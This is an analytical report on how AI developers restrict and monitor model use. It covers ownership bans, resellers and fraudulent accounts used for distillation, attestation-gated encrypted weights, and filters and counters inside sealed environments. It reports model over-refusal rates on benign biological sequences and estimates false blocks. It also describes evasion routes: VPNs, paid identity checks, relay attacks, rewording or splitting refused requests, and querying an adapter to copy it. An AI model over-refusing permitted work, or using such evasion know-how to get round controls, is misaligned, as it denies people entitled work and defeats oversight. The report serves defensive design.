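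Cancelling the contract might also have left SpaceX still handling the outputs of OpenAI's models. Constantin points out that programmers could have kept using the models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices. Their prompts and the models' answers would presumably still have passed through SpaceX's software.

### Excluding customers by ownership

Anthropic excludes some customers because of who owns them. Its terms already prohibited use in certain places, including China, but companies from those places kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled by such companies wherever they operate, including any that they own more than 50 per cent of, directly or indirectly. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share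 data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the policy could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Defending Anthropic's record on national security, Amodei said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. He did not break down the figure.

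An API key shows which account sent a request but not who owns the company behind it. The developer has to learn that from company registers and documents, and then trust that the account holder is the real user. A rule based on ownership therefore works well against a company that signs contracts in its own name, but less well against one willing to hide. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names ByteDance and Ant Financial among companies that allegedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud and VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

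### Resellers and false accounts

Resellers sell access to customers who want to evade a developer's controls. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers from more than 16 million exchanges. It said that laboratories get this access from commercial proxy services that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

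Some resellers pose as ordinary business customers. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, relaying a South Korean newspaper's report, describes shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or AWS. The contract, the payment and the server sending the requests may then all be in a permitted country.

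Others pay people to pass the identity checks. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, the Hong Kong-based journalist Francis Cheng interviewed Indonesians who opened Claude accounts for brokers. One woman earned about a dollar for opening an account and buying a subscription with a card the brokers supplied. A student recruited about 20 other people, and each completed job paid roughly three dollars, which she shared with the recruit. Some devices asked for a face check, and the job ended if it failed. A successful check confirmed that a real Indonesian had opened the account, but that person was not going to use it.

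At these prices, an identity check can be weak on its own. Suppose a reseller earns 50 cents a day from each account after paying for the subscription. It recovers a three-dollar recruitment cost in six days, but loses money if Anthropic closes the average account after three. A developer can therefore reduce resellers' profits by making accounts harder to open or by detecting false ones sooner.

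Detection does not always require reading prompts. Anthropic traced the three laboratories' accounts partly through network addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, request metadata matched the public profiles of a laboratory's senior staff. But Anthropic also relied on the content of the prompts. A single request for help with data analysis seems harmless, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts were suspicious. A developer that saw no text could still notice the volume and timing of the requests, but not that they were similar.

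Anthropic has since tightened its checks. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a wave of account closures among people in Hong Kong who had connected through VPNs. Many had registered through Singaporean network addresses and used foreign payment details. A VPN hides a customer's location, but people also use VPNs for privacy in countries where Claude is available, so a developer that treats VPN use as proof of evasion will punish some legitimate customers.

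EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, makes eligibility depend on location and ownership, with identity checks in some cases. Some users said that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. A passport is imperfect evidence of either location or ownership, since a Chinese citizen may live in a permitted country and work for a company with no Chinese owner.

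Even so, a reseller's customer is in a much weaker position than someone with a copy of the weights. When Anthropic closes the account, the customer has to buy access again, which gives Anthropic another chance to detect the purchase.

### When a cloud company holds the weights

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company that runs it on its own servers, and the developer may not see any of their prompts. Claude Gov, which the Department of War has used through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, is an extreme case. According to the district court, Anthropic only provided the model to the Department or its main contractor. Once the model was in place, Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. Anthropic had reason to stress this, because the government had accused it of keeping a back door, but the government offered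 no evidence to the contrary.

In that position, a developer can still influence the model through training before delivery, and any refusals it trains in will remain when the model runs on the partner's servers. Those refusals are hard to correct later. The court notes that Anthropic could not update a Claude model like ordinary software and had to train a new one to replace it. The cloud providers and the Department then tested each new model before approving it. The Department could have kept the old model, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can switch its customers to a stricter version overnight.

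The developer can also withhold future models, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor. It has to rely on its cloud partner for everything else. The partner runs the account and permission checks, so it can turn away prohibited customers, count requests and end access on an agreed date without showing the developer any prompts. The developer can require these checks in its contract and ask for monthly totals, which it may need anyway to calculate its share of the revenue.

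A cloud partner's interests may differ from the developer's. Suppose a hospital rents its data storage and email from the same cloud company that runs the model. A clerk tells the developer that the personnel department has been using the model to rank job applicants, which breaks one of the developer's conditions, and the developer asks the cloud company to suspend the hospital. The cloud company risks losing a much larger account over a condition it did not write, so it may ask for proof the developer does not have. The developer could threaten to stop supplying the cloud company, but carrying out the threat would cut off every other customer who uses the model there.

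Using several cloud partners also gives an excluded customer more places to seek access. The proxy networks that Anthropic describes spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, so no single operator saw all of the traffic. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators of this activity with cloud providers and other laboratories. If these indicators are network addresses and payment details, partners can use them to refuse customers without disclosing anyone's prompts.

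A partner that can read the weights could also copy them, just as a hospital with the same access could, although a large cloud company may deserve more of the developer's trust than most customers do.

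## Encrypted weights and the conditional release of keys

A developer that does not trust a hospital or a cloud company with readable weights can send encrypted ones and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes a check of its hardware and software, called attestation. NVIDIA's reference design for customers' own servers works this way. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". This is true of terms about hardware and software, but not of terms about what the model is used for.

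### How the key reaches the machine

The developer first builds a guest image, a package containing an operating system, the program that serves the model and the software that collects attestation evidence. It signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes a key-release policy, the test that a machine's evidence must pass for the machine to receive the decryption key. The policy relies on reference values, such as the measurement of the approved image and the approved versions of the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The hospital receives the image and the encrypted weights. The decryption key and the policy go to a key manager, which NVIDIA places on the customer's premises.

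Whoever runs the hospital's servers then switches on the protected modes of the processor and the graphics chip, and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one, and a confidential one keeps its memory inside a trusted execution environment. The virtual machine is now running but cannot yet read the weights. Five steps remain:

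1. A verifier, the service that checks evidence, sends the virtual machine a nonce, a fresh random number for use only once.
2. Software inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the graphics chip, together with measurements of the image. The evidence includes the nonce.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
4. The key broker, the part of the key manager that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and whether the verifier accepted the evidence. It then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
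5. The serving program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting the hospital's requests.

The nonce prevents replay, in which a technician records the evidence from a legitimate launch and sends it again from a machine running other software. The recording contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it. The image's measurement exposes altered software, such as a serving program with an extra line that writes the readable weights to disk. The firmware check stops the hospital from reinstalling old firmware to exploit a known security flaw.

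The signatures on the evidence trace back to the chip's manufacturer, so a program that only imitates a protected processor fails the test. The verifier also rejects any chip whose certificate the manufacturer has revoked, for example because someone extracted the chip's key. Finally, it checks that the graphics chip's protection is switched on, because otherwise the hospital could read the weights in that chip's memory.

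A dishonest hospital could also try a relay, in which it obtains genuine evidence from an approved machine and submits it from an unapproved one to get the key there. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains how the Weight Custody Manifest, the company's open standard for key release, defends against this. The approved machine creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed evidence. The broker then encrypts the model key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. The unapproved machine doesn't have that private key, so it cannot decrypt the model key even if it receives it.

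### An accepted request and a refused one

Suppose the developer gives the hospital's key manager the six rules below. The measurements are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Evidence | Rule in the policy | Monday's request | Tuesday's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number just issued | Matches | Matches |
| Guest image | Measurement 4f1c | 4f1c | a93e |
| Processor firmware | Version 12 or later | 12 | 12 |
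| Graphics chip | H100 with protected mode on | H100, on | H100, on |
| Server | One of the eight on the list | Server 3 | Server 3 |
| Certificates | None revoked | None revoked | None revoked |
| Result | | Key sent | Key refused |

On Monday the hospital starts server 3 with the approved image and receives the key. That evening a technician changes the serving program so that it also files each summary in the hospital's archive. When the server restarts on Tuesday, five of the six rules still match, but the image has a new measurement, so the broker withholds the key. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, the system must "fail closed" if the evidence does not match the policy.

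The technician meant no harm, but a measurement shows only that the software has changed, not whether the change is dangerous. The hospital therefore has to ask the developer to review the new version and add its measurement to the policy. Routine maintenance can cause the same problem. If the policy listed exact firmware versions instead of a minimum, an urgent security update could leave the hospital without its model until the developer approved it. A hospital that relies on the model for diagnosis would want the contract to set a deadline for the developer's response.

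The policy also takes effect only when a machine requests a key. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in firmware version 12 on Wednesday, and the developer raises the minimum to 13. A server that has been running since Monday already has the key and can keep using the flawed firmware until someone restarts it. The Weight Custody Manifest addresses this by requiring the protected software to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique warns that a program can record that it has stopped without having erased the key from memory, so the developer has to check the erasure separately.

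The key broker's position also limits which conditions it can enforce. It can refuse a server that isn't on the list, or every server after 31 December. It can count how often the hospital starts the model but not how many summaries the model writes, so a monthly cap on summaries needs a counter inside the virtual machine.

### What the developer and the hospital still have to trust

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties, four of which matter most here.

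| Party | Controls | Should have no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, guest image and key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operating logs |
| Owner of the data | Who uses the model, what goes in, where outputs go and which logs to keep | Readable weights and model keys |
| Operator of the servers | Host machines, firmware updates, network and power | Readable weights, model keys and the virtual machine's decrypted memory |
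| Key-release authority | Reference values, verification rules and the key manager's settings | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

The design treats the hospital's own IT staff as potential attackers. It should stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying readable weights from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. The operator can still switch the server off or block its network access, and NVIDIA does not claim to prevent that.

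NVIDIA also lists several attacks that the design does not stop. One exploits flaws in the approved image's code, which attestation does not detect. For example, a carefully written request might make the serving program return part of its memory, including some of the weights. Siddique similarly notes that if the approved program has a function for exporting weights, attestation does not remove it. The developer therefore has to review its serving program as carefully as it guards its keys.

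The design also does not protect against physical attacks or against side channels, such as timing or power use, from which an observer may infer secret data. A compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service can defeat the design without touching the server.

The hospital also takes a risk, because the developer supplies the image that will process readable patient records. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious image or an application that logs the records. The hospital can reduce this risk by controlling the virtual machine's network connections, so that a hidden copy of the records cannot leave. It can also demand an independent audit or a reproducible build, which lets an outsider compile the source code and check that the result matches the approved image.

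NVIDIA also requires records of attestation and key release. These must not contain prompts, responses or customer data. If the hospital shares the records, the developer can learn that server 3 started on Monday with the approved image.

### Who runs the key broker

NVIDIA puts the key manager on the customer's premises, so the hospital can restart its servers when its internet connection is down. The same arrangement could serve an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. But the hospital has both the encrypted weights and the decryption key in its building, and keeping them apart depends on the key manager's own security and its administrator's honesty.

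NVIDIA assigns key release to an authority that does not run the servers. In a hospital, however, the same IT director may supervise both the team that manages the keys and the team that runs the servers. The director could order the key manager's administrator to add the measurement of an altered software image to the approved list. The altered image would then pass every check, and the key broker would send it the key. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, can make it difficult to copy the key out. It doesn't help if the administrator can change the policy, because the device will then release the key to whatever software the administrator has approved.

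The developer could run the broker on its own premises. It could then tighten the policy or stop releasing keys without anyone's cooperation, and it would still see no prompts. The hospital would need a connection to the developer every time it launched the model, so a fault in the developer's data centre could stop the hospital from restarting it. The hospital would also have to accept that the developer could refuse it a key, for instance during a dispute over money.

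An independent company could hold the key for both sides. The Weight Custody Manifest provides for a custodian to run the key-release service. The developer and the custodian both sign the manifest, a document that identifies the weights and sets out the release policy. To approve altered software, the custodian would need the developer's signature on a new manifest.

This works only if the identity of the correct manifest is set in the broker's configuration beforehand, as in Siddique's example. Otherwise the hospital could write a lenient manifest and submit it with two valid signatures from keys it created itself. Even with this safeguard, a dishonest person configuring the broker could make it accept the hospital's version.

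If the key manager has to be in the hospital's building, the developer could require it to run in its own trusted execution environment. The developer would check that environment remotely before uploading the key, and could require software that accepts only policies the developer has signed. The administrator could then switch off the key manager but not change its rules. This moves much of the developer's trust from the administrator to the hardware, which is still in a building the hospital controls.

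Without such a safeguard, a developer that lets the hospital administer the key manager has given up most of its control. A small hospital might agree to an independent custodian, but a defence ministry with an air-gapped network is likely to insist on its own administrators. The developer's technical control may therefore be weakest with the customers that are hardest to sue.

### Putting the rules in the weight file or the chip

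The release rules can be stored in the weight file itself. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this by extending Safetensors, a popular file format whose readable header lists a model's tensors, or arrays of weights, and their positions in the file. CryptoTensors keeps the header readable but encrypts each tensor with its own random key, and encrypts those keys with a master key. The header also holds the encrypted keys, the release rules and a digital signature. A developer can post such a file publicly and give the master key only to approved users.

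The file can contain local and remote rules. The program that loads the model checks the local rules on the deployer's machine, and a remote key broker checks the remote rules before it sends the master key. A dishonest hospital could rewrite its loading program to skip the local rules, so the developer can rely on those rules only if the broker first confirms that the program is unaltered. The hospital cannot loosen the remote rules by editing them, because the edit would invalidate the signature.

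But it could keep an older copy of the file, in which the developer had set looser rules. The signature on that copy is genuine, so a broker that checks only the signature would accept it. The developer can prevent this by telling the broker which version is current, much as happens with the manifest in Siddique's example.

Zhu and colleagues aim to stop an attacker who has the file but not the keys, such as a thief with a stolen backup disk. They assume the key broker is trustworthy and don't address how to protect it. Their software needs no special hardware, so once an authorised user has the master key, it decrypts the tensors into ordinary memory and keeps them there for reuse. The hospital could launch the model legitimately once and copy the decrypted weights from memory. On its own, CryptoTensors therefore protects the developer against outsiders but not against the deployer the licence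 is supposed to restrict. To hold the hospital to the licence, the developer would have to combine the format with a confidential virtual machine, which is possible because the format's rules can take attestation reports into account.

Some devices operate outside server rooms and have no reliable connection to a broker. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) considers small devices in which the processor and the AI accelerator share memory. On one such device, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, Naskar extracted every weight of three small models, byte for byte. The attack needed administrator privileges but did not exploit any security flaw, so anyone who administers such a device can copy an unprotected model from it.

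Tessera ties the model's key to one device and one application. Suppose the hospital buys a portable scanner with a diagnostic model inside. The scanner's manufacturer has placed a unique private key in the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The developer takes the model's decryption key, adds a digest of the application's signing certificate, and encrypts both with the scanner's public key. Only a secure area of that scanner's chip can decrypt the package. The secure area checks that the application requesting the model has the right certificate, then passes the model's key to a decryption circuit between the main memory and the accelerator.

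The circuit decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time, and readable weights appear only briefly in the accelerator's own memory. This is meant to defeat some physical attacks that NVIDIA's design leaves out of scope, such as tapping the connections to the main memory or freezing the memory chips to preserve their contents. Naskar still assumes that nobody opens the chip.

A scanner with its package can work in an ambulance with no connection. But the developer decides only once, when it creates the package, because the scanner sends no later requests that the developer could refuse. If the hospital violates its licence, the scanner keeps working unless the approved application has its own expiry check. Even that check may not be enough. The package identifies the application by its signing certificate, not its version, so an older version without the check would presumably still pass if it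 had the same certificate.

The design also does not detect changes to the weights, although it keeps them secret. An attacker who can write to main memory could flip bits in the encrypted weights, which would corrupt the decrypted weights and might cause a diagnostic model to misclassify. Naskar considers this the most urgent gap to close before anyone uses the design in a product.

### The cost in speed

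Encrypting a model makes it slower to start but doesn't have to slow its answers. Zhu and colleagues timed six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and an ordinary hard disk. They did not name the accelerator. The table gives loading times for four of the models in two common serving programs, Transformers and vLLM.

| Parameters | Transformers, unencrypted | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, unencrypted | vLLM, encrypted |
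|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
| 8 billion | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| 14 billion | 9.6 s | 50.2 s | 3.1 s | 61.9 s |
| 32 billion | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Zhu and colleagues describe the loading slowdown in vLLM as about eightfold on average, but their measurements range from about 6 to 20 times and average about 13. Once the model had loaded, its speed stayed within about 6 per cent of normal in Transformers and 3 per cent in vLLM. A hospital that restarts its server once a month would hardly notice two extra minutes. At the loading speed of the largest vLLM test, a two-terabyte model would take nearly an hour to load on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

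Much of the delay comes from the prototype's software. When Zhu and colleagues loaded one tensor of about 300 megabytes, the process took 0.41 seconds. Decryption took 0.055 seconds of that, and copying and converting the data took most of the rest. More efficient software could therefore load encrypted models much faster.

Tessera has to decrypt weights continuously while the model runs, so delays would matter more. Its circuit can prepare the decryption of each piece of data before the data arrives, using only the memory address. On three test platforms, this preparation took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds, while fetching the data took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds. Naskar projects a 1.6 per cent loss of memory bandwidth. Nobody has yet manufactured the chip, so Naskar based this projection on existing processors, and calls the modelled speeds idealised upper bounds.

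A hospital using NVIDIA's design would also want to know how much the protected modes of its processor and graphics chips slow each request. These figures don't measure that slowdown, because Zhu and colleagues ran their tests in ordinary software containers and Naskar modelled small devices.

### Tests and deployments

OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as a developer preview, and Siddique describes the specification as pre-1.0. His published example uses the same kind of test as the hospital's policy. He submitted an approved measurement and the broker released the key. He then submitted a different one and the broker refused, giving the reason that the measurement was not on the accepted list.

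The example used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, with no model weights or protected hardware. Help Net Security reports that the public demonstration runs the broker and the model's software in one ordinary program. The accompanying suite of 91 checks also uses artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. Passing the suite shows that the code follows the standard's rules, but a developer would still have to test the hardware the hospital plans to run the model on.

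Besides its key-release exchange on an H100, OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These are the company's own results, and a successful key exchange in a cloud data centre doesn't show how well the system would resist a customer with physical access to the machine. Fortanix's evidence is a marketing testimonial from ElevenLabs, which suggests that its product is used commercially on customers' own servers.

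Cohere's Model Vault also uses confidential computing, as Kerner reports, but to protect customers' data instead of the weights. Because Cohere hosts the model, the product provides little evidence about whether the hardware can keep weights from a customer that owns the server.

Google and AWS put advanced models in customers' buildings by managing the hardware themselves. The supplier therefore operates the servers, a role that NVIDIA's design leaves to a party the developer need not trust. At a hospital, for example, staff could still physically reach the machines, but they would not administer them or choose their software. A customer that won't let a supplier manage equipment inside its network would need something closer to NVIDIA's design, and the developer would have to rely more on the hardware and on whoever runs the key broker.

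## Rules enforced inside the sealed environment

The developer writes the guest image that receives the key, so it can build usage rules into that image. If a technician removes a rule, the image's measurement changes, the broker withholds the key, and the hospital can't run the model. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* applies this to settings as well as code, so any change to "policy-relevant configuration" changes the measurements. The developer must make sure every setting that matters is measured. If a filter read its list of banned topics from an ordinary file on the hospital's disk, a technician could empty the file without changing the measurement.

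| Rule | What the approved image contains | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A classifier that blocks recognisable job screening | Requests the classifier fails to recognise |
| Usage counter | A program that stops the model after 100,000 summaries a month | What those summaries are for |
| Output limit | A serving program that returns text up to a set length and none of the model's internal numbers | What people do with the text |
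| Ban on fine-tuning | No training program, and no way to install one | Training a different model on the answers |

Fine-tuning, which is further training that alters a model, can cheaply remove refusals the developer trained in. The developer can prevent it mostly by leaving out the software and access it requires. NVIDIA's image contains only the serving program and a few supporting components, and it disables interactive login, so the hospital's staff cannot add a training program while the image is running. NVIDIA does allow emergency access with separate approval. A developer that grants this access should assume that whoever uses it can bypass the rules.

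### A blocked request

Suppose a personnel officer at the hospital asks the model to rank twelve CVs for a nursing post.

1. Her computer encrypts the request so that only the approved virtual machine can read it.
2. The virtual machine decrypts the request in protected memory and passes it to the filter.
3. The filter gives it a score of 0.97 for job screening. The image blocks anything above 0.80.
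4. The serving program sends back a fixed refusal, and the main model never receives the request.
5. The serving program erases the request and the score.

The officer sees the refusal, but her request and the score stay on the hospital's machines. Software has inspected every word she typed, but this is not monitoring, because the developer learns at most that the server received its key on Monday. Claude Gov, by contrast, recorded a risk score for each prompt but blocked nothing.

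When rules are enforced inside the sealed environment, the developer never receives a hospital's patient records, so it cannot lose them or hand them to a court. Nor can it study the hospital's work to build a competing product. A defence ministry would value this secrecy even more. But the arrangement does not help a deployer that objects to being restricted rather than to being watched. Refusals are just as inconvenient, and a doctor who gets a mistaken one can't ask the developer to look it up.

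The developer also gives up the ability to see refusals. It cannot tell a hospital with none from one with a thousand, or notice the officer who keeps rewording her request until something gets through. A monthly count of refusals would help, but it would be a mild form of monitoring because it would give some indication of what people are trying to do.

### Counters that survive a restart

A usage counter also has to keep its count when the hospital restores an old copy of the virtual machine. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a remedy for a related problem. In its example, a business partner may receive at most 100 answers with log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word. These scores help anyone trying to train an imitation of the model. The count is kept in protected storage, outside the part of the system that an administrator can restore. When the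 partner requests answer 101, the model may still compute it, but a gate at the exit blocks its release. If the partner restores a copy of the machine that shows only 20 releases, the protected count remains 100.

The hospital's eight servers could share its monthly allowance in a similar way. Das suggests dividing an allowance into separate portions, so each server might get 12,500 summaries and not need to consult the others. Crashes are harder to handle. If a server fails after reserving a summary but before delivering it, restoring that summary to the allowance might let the hospital collect it twice, while counting it as used might punish an honest user. Das leaves that choice to whoever builds the system.

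*Beyond Attestation* is an internet draft, a working document without official approval, circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Das describes himself as an independent inventor, and the IETF (2026) lists a patent disclosure that he filed for the draft on 31 August. His accompanying software runs in Python with a small database, and he warns against inferring production speeds from it. He also says that the design does nothing about ordinary answers, which are enough for most distillation, and that an insider who controls the hardware can defeat it.

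Cai, An and colleagues at Peking University built a more complete prototype called PKUS, a system for renting out specialist knowledge (*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, 2025). The owner of the knowledge trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The larger model runs on the operator's ordinary graphics chips, and the adapter runs only inside a trusted execution environment.

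Before the adapter is loaded, the owner and the operator agree on a table of permitted clients. Each entry can include an expiry date and a maximum number of requests, which Cai and colleagues call a lease. Their protocol, AegisProto, puts a digest of this table in the attestation report and ties the adapter's encryption to the same digest. If the operator starts the environment with a different table, the adapter will not decrypt. The owner can later sign a change to the table, or order the environment to erase the adapter and return a signed confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the erasure may have failed.

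Splitting the work this way keeps requests fairly fast. With the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, the average request took 8.3 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds with no protection and 86.2 seconds with the whole model inside the protected processor. A comparison system based on homomorphic encryption took more than 90 minutes. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training methods.

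Cai and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, but they assessed security only by argument and seem to have missed an attack. The operator's graphics chip sends the adapter a list of numbers and receives a correction, which is a fixed matrix multiplied by that list. A dishonest operator could send a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and the reply would be one column of the matrix. After a few thousand such queries per layer, the operator would have a copy of the adapter. A cap on clients' requests would not help much, because the chip queries the adapter many times for every word of an answer. PKUS would need to limit what the adapter returns to the operator, as well as which clients may use it.

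### Proof that a filter ran

Key release establishes which filter was in the image at launch. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) also attach evidence to each answer. They place a public filter, or guardrail, in a trusted execution environment and run a private AI agent behind it. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or web search. The hardware signs a statement with each answer, containing the filter's measurement and a digest of the request and answer. Anyone who has the text can check that it matches the digest. A hospital could use such a statement to show that a disputed summary had passed through the required filter.

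Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to alter the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and the check caught them all. The protected environment made filtering and answering 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each signature took about a tenth of a second. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary one. Their prototype sent text to outside services for both the filter and the main model, so a hospital that wanted to keep its prompts in the building would have to run both models itself, which needs a much larger machine.

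The filter was also much less reliable than the proof. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and 41 per cent of its warnings were wrong. Nearly half of the unsafe content could get through even if every answer carried a valid proof, so Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

Besides proving that a filter ran, a developer could prove how well it performs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for loading a secret model and secret test questions into one sealed environment, which runs the test and publishes a signed score tied to digests of the model and the test. A later user can check that the model answering them is the one that earned the score. Applied to a filter, this method would let the developer prove the filter's catch rate without revealing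 the test requests, and let the hospital measure false alarms on its clinical notes without showing them to the developer.

Their prototype was slow because it used only ordinary processors. It ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment and $0.12 on the graphics chip, about 48 times as much. They expect a graphics chip with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Audits are occasional, so even the higher cost might be acceptable for a small test.

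An agent's actions give a developer something more definite to check than text does. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment that lets regulators check an AI system before its release. A monitor inside the sealed environment compares each of an agent's actions with a signed list of permitted tools and system calls, and blocks anything else. Attestation added less than 1 per cent to the running time on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. But KNOX draws up the list from each user's prompt, and the paper assumes that the attackers are not the users but outsiders who try to hijack an agent with instructions hidden in, for example, a web page. If a hospital clerk openly asks the agent to email a patient's file to the insurer, the list will include email. A separate check against privacy law might still stop her, but it relies on a language model's judgement, which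 can be wrong. A developer that wanted to bind the hospital would do better to leave the email tool out of the image. KNOX also records every action for regulators to verify, and passing those records to the developer would be a form of monitoring.

### False alarms and missed requests

Suppose the hospital sends a million requests and 100 of them are forbidden. The filter catches 90 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of permitted ones.

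| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forbidden requests | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 permitted requests | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only about one in twelve of the filter's blocks is correct. The filter is good, but permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 10,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false blocks than correct ones. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 permitted requests.

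At 100,000 summaries a month, the hospital would see about three false blocks a day. That is tolerable if doctors can write those summaries by hand, but it means the developer can't treat a block as evidence of a violation. If the image shut itself down after 20 blocks to stop people from retrying, false blocks alone would lock out an honest hospital within a week.

Without a shutdown rule, the personnel officer can keep rewording a refused request. If each rewording had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, she would have a better than even chance after seven attempts and a 90 per cent chance after 22. Her attempts would not be independent, since a filter that catches one version may catch similar ones, but she can also learn from each refusal. A wording that gets through probably exists. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal verification, which checks whole regions of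 a classifier's internal representations mathematically, and found "safety holes" in every filter it tested.

False-alarm rates can also be far higher than 0.1 per cent when permitted and forbidden material look alike. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening for dangerous biological designs, reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 per cent of toxin sequences and 6.6 per cent of benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 and 37.6 per cent. At Opus 4.8's rates, the hospital's million requests would produce 76 correct refusals and about 66,000 mistaken ones. These rates are for the models' own refusals, not a separate filter's. Ordinary clinical notes should trigger far fewer mistaken refusals, but a genetics laboratory's requests under the same kind of licence might not.

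The officer can also avoid the filter by asking for one harmless-looking summary per applicant. A sealed environment could counter this by keeping a private history and examining related requests together, still without telling the developer. The history would need the same protection as the counter, or the hospital could erase it by restoring an old copy of the machine. It would also have to cover all eight servers and any accounts the officer borrows. A longer history would make more innocent work resemble a forbidden pattern, such as an occupational health doctor summarising the records of twelve nurses. These measures would not stop the insurer from waiting for a doctor's legitimate summary and reading it outside the environment.

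### Whether the hospital can trust the image

The hospital also has reason to be suspicious, because the developer's image might copy patient records out, by accident or on purpose, and its administrators cannot look inside the sealed environment to check.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so the hospital needs both an audit of the source code and a reproducible build. PKUS makes its build reproducible by fixing the version of every component and the compiler settings, so that every rebuild has the same measurement. Schnabl and colleagues publish their image and build scripts, since only the weights and the test material need to stay secret.

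Publishing a filter lets a dishonest user practise evading it on a private copy, which Jin and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their own design. A developer could instead publish all the program code but keep the filter's weights encrypted. The hospital would not know exactly what the filter blocks, but the weights could not open a network connection by themselves, because they are only numbers that the published program multiplies.

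The hospital runs the network, so it can also limit the damage without trusting the image. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends controlling outgoing traffic, restricting access to files and giving each program the fewest permissions it needs. The hospital's firewall could let the virtual machine connect only to the record system and the key broker. If the developer runs the broker, a malicious image could still send data out through that connection by hiding it in any field that is supposed to look random. At 32 hidden bytes per hourly renewal, a five-kilobyte patient record would take about a week to get out. That is too slow for bulk copying, but a ministry protecting a few short secrets might still insist on a broker inside its own building.

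### Governing the hardware instead of restricting access

Some writers want to build rules into computing hardware generally, instead of restricting access to models. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case in *The Open-Weight Paradox* from the position of countries that cannot train advanced models. He argues that if developers and governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, demand moves to places where nobody can supervise it. In his account, employees use banned tools, governments depend more on foreign clouds, and customers turn to suppliers with fewer rules. He would let weights circulate and put the safeguards in the chips that run them. One proposal he relies on, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a small processor to each AI chip to check and enforce rules about its use.

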